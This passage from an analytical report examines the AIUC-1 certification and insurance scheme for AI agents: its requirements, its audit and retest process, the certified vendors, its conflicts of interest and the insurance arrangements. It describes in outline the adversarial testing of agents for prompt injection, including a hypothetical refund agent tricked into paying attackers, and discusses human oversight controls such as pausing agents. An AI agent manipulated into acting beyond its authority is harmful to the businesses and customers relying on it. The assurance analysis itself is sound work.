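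AIUC also has "technical contributors", among them MITRE, Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud, Cisco, the law firm Orrick and CSA. The title could mean that an institution approved the text or that one of its employees commented on a draft. Only some contributors have said publicly what they think of the standard. Orrick's John Bautista, who helped to create it, told Goldman that it would make adopting AI "massively simple". CSA has gone further by listing the certificate in its registry. But the announcements that name MITRE, Stanford and MIT quote nobody from them, so a vendor shouldn't imply that those institutions endorse AIUC-1.

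Other contributors have a stake in the certificate. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, is both a "founding technical contributor" and a certified vendor, so it helped shape the standard that it then passed. *AIUC-1*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, praises the standard and discloses that its author has joined the consortium. The article also calls the group the "AI Use Case Consortium", but the "U" stands for "underwriting", and readers who don't know this could miss the connection with insurance.

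arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, is cooler. It describes AIUC-1 as an "attempt" at a standard and warns that a single small company drives it.

### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, came with the text of the 15 July release of AIUC-1, which has 51 active requirements in six groups.

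| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

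AIUC's worked example is an unauthorised refund, which fits Pellory exactly. Pellory would have to show an auditor the agent's permitted tools, its transaction limits and a log of its tool calls. An outside tester would then try to make the agent pay refunds it shouldn't. These checks are much closer to David C's advice than a phrase filter is. But AIUC-1 also calls for input filters, and no requirement forbids an agent from having all three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta.

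At least five of the 51 requirements are optional, and which of the others apply depends on what the agent does. Each requirement is divided into controls that a vendor "should" have and controls that it "may" have. AIUC treats the "may" controls as supplemental, so "should" apparently means "must". This could mislead anyone used to ISO standards, in which "should" marks a recommendation.

Much of the human oversight in AIUC-1 is optional. Vendors can choose whether to require human approval for sensitive tool calls, flag high-risk outputs for human review, and let users pause or stop the agent. Leaving out approval may matter little, given how readily Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. The ability to stop an agent is harder to treat as optional, since AIUC itself recommends to the FSB that staff at financial institutions should be able to pause an agent and that someone should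 test whether this works.

AIUC revises the standard during the year and publishes a log of the changes. In the first quarter of 2026 it merged two pairs of requirements. The first merger combined the approval of system changes with accountability. Before raising its refund cap from £200 to £500, for example, Pellory would need to decide whether such a change requires approval, name the person responsible, and keep evidence of the decision. The second merged a requirement to share transparency reports into a broader documentation requirement. This is now optional, so a vendor can get the certificate without publishing such a report.

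The mergers explain some of the conflicting published numbers. Aguardic, which sells software for meeting the standard, counted 49 active requirements before the July release. The two requirements added since then are probably those on leaked passwords and on security flaws in code that an agent writes, because they come last in their groups. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, also predates July and gives 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The two probable additions contain six mandatory and five optional controls, so the current totals are probably about 70 of each.

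AIUC links the requirements to other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists. Schellman says the standard "operationalizes" them, which is a fair description for OWASP. An AIUC-1 auditor can check whether Pellory enforces a limit on refunds, whereas OWASP's entry on excessive agency has no pass mark.

Despite the links, not every reference is up to date. The July release suggests the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks as a basis for testing, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition elsewhere in the same response.

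### How an agent gets its certificate

Pellory would begin by choosing which agent to certify. Sigman (2026), a manager at Schellman, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. But the vendor decides, so if Pellory also had a chatbot that told customers when shops were open, it could certify the chatbot and leave out the agent that pays refunds.

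AIUC then compares Pellory's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps add whatever is missing. Next, it attacks the agent to test for prompt injection, invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. According to TecnoAndroid, AI runs the tests and analyses the results, and people make the final check.

The auditor's review comes next. Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited firms, describes reviewing an agent's production code, configuration and logs. This can catch problems that an attack might miss, such as a refund cap that applies in the test system but not in the one customers use. AIUC reviews the auditor's material along with its own test results and issues the certificate. Sigman says the whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

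AIUC repeats its attacks at least every three months, and the auditor returns once a year. Testing is far less frequent under most of the schemes that vendors cite. Still, if Pellory switched to a new model the day after AIUC's tests, Pellory's own staff might be the only people testing it for the next three months.

Schellman became the first auditor in February 2026. Sensiba became fully accredited in November, after a provisional period and a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched it assess Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service. The certification company BSI also carries out audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. BSI is best known in Britain as the national standards body, so some buyers may wrongly assume that AIUC-1 is a British Standard.

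### Certified vendors and their claims to be first

| Vendor | Announced | What it claims to be |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 11 February 2026 | First with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for voice agents |
| UiPath | March 2026 | First enterprise automation platform |
| Fieldguide | 6 May 2026 | First AI platform for audit and advisory work |
| KPMG | 27 August 2026 | First of the Big Four accounting firms |
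| BlackLine | 18 November 2026 | First "agentic financial operations platform" |

All of these claims can be true at once, because each vendor has chosen its own category. ElevenLabs' claim is about the insurance and doesn't mean that it was the first to be certified. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) attributes BlackLine's claim to the company, which is sensible because few products obviously belong to the category "agentic financial operations platform". Being first also doesn't show how well an agent did.

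KPMG names four more certified vendors without giving dates: Fin, Intercom's customer service agent; Harvey, which sells AI for lawyers; and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. In its announcement, Sensiba says that it audited Cresta, but not whether Cresta received a certificate.

AIUC also praises the vendors it certifies. In Fieldguide's announcement (2026), Dattani calls the company "a category leader for AI safety". Fieldguide's platform also supports AIUC-1 audits, and Dattani says this lets auditors "certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, AIUC told the FSB that certification should not imply "a guarantee of safety". The statement to the FSB is the accurate one, but customers are more likely to read Fieldguide's announcement.

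### What a buyer can find out

Anyone can read the standard, its change log and the list of accredited auditors. However, when vendors announce their results, they usually name the product and the number of tests but leave out how many the agent failed.

The number of tests varies widely. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) mentions more than 5,000 simulated attacks, UiPath more than 2,000 and KPMG more than 900. A simple agent may need fewer tests than a complicated one, so KPMG's lower number doesn't show that its evaluation was easier. But the tests are split among many risks, so there are fewer for each. Suppose 200 of KPMG's tests were prompt injections and its agent resisted them all. The true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

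A buyer should also ask whether the attacks adapt to the agent. AIUC bases its scenarios on real incidents, which makes them realistic, but a list of past attacks is still fixed, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found that fixed tests were misleading. AIUC could show whether its attacks adapt by publishing its method and an overall success rate for each kind of attack, without revealing the prompts.

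No applicant is publicly known to have failed. This may be because AIUC helps vendors close gaps before it tests them, and vendors that can't close them can quietly drop out. If so, a high pass rate could occur under either a demanding standard or a lenient one, and the number of applicants that dropped out would help to show which it is.

AIUC suggests to the FSB that a record of an assessment could identify the exact configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any unresolved findings, and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. If AIUC attached such a record to each of its own certificates, a shop could see whether Pellory's refund agent was in scope and whether Pellory had changed the model since the assessment.

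Until then, buyers have to ask the vendor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting evidence from the latest quarterly retest. He also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society. He is clearly right about the society requirements, both of which let a vendor "implement or document" its guardrails. The warning is less fair to the safety requirements, since three of the 12 call for testing by outsiders.

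Even a detailed certificate covers only the vendor's side. Companies have deployed more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform, and each company can give its agents different instructions and tools. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured a system properly.

### One company in most of the roles

Zeltser thinks AIUC-1 provides useful evidence, but objects to how much of the process is controlled by parties with a stake in the result. The vendor decides what counts as an "agent", because the standard doesn't define the word. The vendor also picks its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be less thorough. AIUC could easily add the missing definition, since it proposed one to the FSB that describes an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and chooses its own actions with some autonomy.

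The worry about auditors' independence is harder to dismiss. Schellman audits UiPath for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, so it would risk two contracts by failing the company on one. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, also praises UiPath and Fieldguide in their press releases for their commitment and the rigour of their testing. None of this is unusual in certification, and Schellman has a reputation to protect. But buyers will find it harder to see auditors as sceptical if the auditors help publicise their clients' success.

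AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, whose criticism Zeltser reports, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, six of the requirements call for regular testing by an outside party, and AIUC currently does that testing, so its standard creates demand for its own work.

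AIUC also assesses work that it has helped vendors complete. The rules for accredited ISO certifiers forbid them to consult for the companies they certify, because most people are lenient about faults in their own advice. Accreditation doesn't protect against this problem in AIUC-1, because AIUC itself accredits the auditors. An auditor that objected to how AIUC ran a test would be challenging the body that decides whether it can keep doing AIUC-1 audits.

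Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings turned out to be too high. The comparison is reasonable because AIUC-1 was itself modelled partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

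Beginning this way makes practical sense because few firms know how to attack an AI agent, and using one tester makes results easier to compare. AIUC can also add a requirement within months, whereas ISO took four years to publish ISO/IEC 27090. These reasons will weaken as the field grows. AIUC could let laboratories such as SecureIQLab or NSS Labs run some of the tests, and ask an outside body to accredit the auditors. The American body ANAB already accredits Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001.

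AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". A gap in AIUC's tests would affect every AIUC-1 certificate.

### Who pays when a certified agent causes a loss?

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly. Their argument depends on whether AIUC itself pays the claims. If it does, it would differ from the credit rating agencies, which didn't have to repay investors when a highly rated bond failed.

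Other insurers seem to carry most or all of the risk. AIUC credits "leading insurers" with offering the ElevenLabs policy, and TBPN Digest says that traditional insurers back it. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's statement that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million. A single claim of that size would use about nine-tenths of the money AIUC has raised, so the company could hardly carry such policies alone.

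AIUC hasn't disclosed whether it shares in the losses, takes a commission from the insurers, or both. Suppose a vendor pays a premium of $200,000 and its agent then causes an insured loss of $5 million. If AIUC takes a 15 percent commission and bears no losses, it keeps $30,000 and pays nothing towards the claim. If it takes on a tenth of the risk in return for a tenth of the premium, it receives $20,000 and pays $500,000. The founders' argument works well in the second case, but in the first, AIUC earns more by certifying more agents, including some that it perhaps should have failed.

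Even if AIUC earned a commission, it would still have a reason to care about losses. Insurers that paid out on several certified agents would raise their prices or stop working with AIUC, and its certificates would lose much of their value. But this could take years, and the risk to their reputations didn't stop credit rating agencies from issuing inflated ratings.

The reply has a second gap. Even if AIUC bore every insured loss, the incentive would apply only to agents that have insurance. UiPath, Fieldguide and KPMG don't mention a policy in their announcements. If they have none, a disaster involving one of their agents would embarrass AIUC, but it wouldn't have to pay a claim.

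AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives some support to the general idea. It discusses proposed laws under which developers of the most advanced AI would choose and pay their own certifiers. It objects to the same conflict of interest as Zeltser does, and recommends compulsory liability insurance so that insurers would risk their own capital on their judgement. By that reasoning, the most trustworthy judgement of Pellory's agent would come from whichever company has to pay for its mistakes. If that is an outside insurer, a buyer would learn more from whether it offers cover, and at what price, than from AIUC's certificate.

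Insurers may not know much yet either, because they normally set prices using years of claims, and agents have almost no claims history. AIUC presents its test results as a substitute, so for now an insurer may be relying on the same tests as the buyer.

The insurance is still useful, whatever it does for AIUC's incentives. According to TBPN Digest, the ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements. Pellory's customers might reasonably prefer a vendor that can pay compensation to one that has only a certificate. Neely suggests asking who underwrites an agent and what the policy excludes. A shop should check in particular whether the policy covers refunds that an attacker tricks the agent into paying, since a policy for false statements might not.

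### Recognition by CSA and the accountants

On 30 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) announced that companies in its STAR registry could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their listings. The trustmark is separate from the levels of STAR for AI. To add it, a company needs a STAR listing and an AIUC-1 certificate, and CSA doesn't test the agent again.

Jim Reavis, CSA's chief executive, said that the registry would help companies find partners that had "independently validated their approach" to AI. This is a clear endorsement by the publisher of another framework, and it goes well beyond a mapping between two documents. CSA is one of AIUC-1's technical contributors, so its opinion isn't entirely independent. CSA didn't explain in the announcement how it had assessed AIUC's testing or its conflicts of interest, or whether either organisation pays the other.

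Both organisations gain from the arrangement. AIUC-1 certificates become easier to find because they appear next to documents that buyers already consult, and certified vendors have a new reason to join CSA's registry. The trustmark also gives buyers evidence from attacks, which CSA's levels lack.

The trustmark could also mislead them. AIUC certifies particular agents, but CSA's listings mostly describe companies, and Reavis spoke of "AIUC-1 certified organizations". If Pellory got only its opening-hours chatbot certified, a trustmark on the company's listing could make its refund agent look certified too. CSA could prevent this by showing the certified agent's name and the date of its last retest beside the mark.

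In October, AIUC gained a more powerful partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the body behind SOC 2. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two had joined in offering a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes this as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Combining them makes sense because AIUC-1 covers attacks on the agent that a SOC 2 report can leave out.

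The partnership gives AIUC-1 some of the outside authority that Zeltser found missing, but it doesn't seem to have changed who oversees the auditors, because Sensiba was still calling AIUC "the accrediting body" two weeks later. If the AICPA took over accreditation, AIUC would no longer choose the firms that check part of its work.
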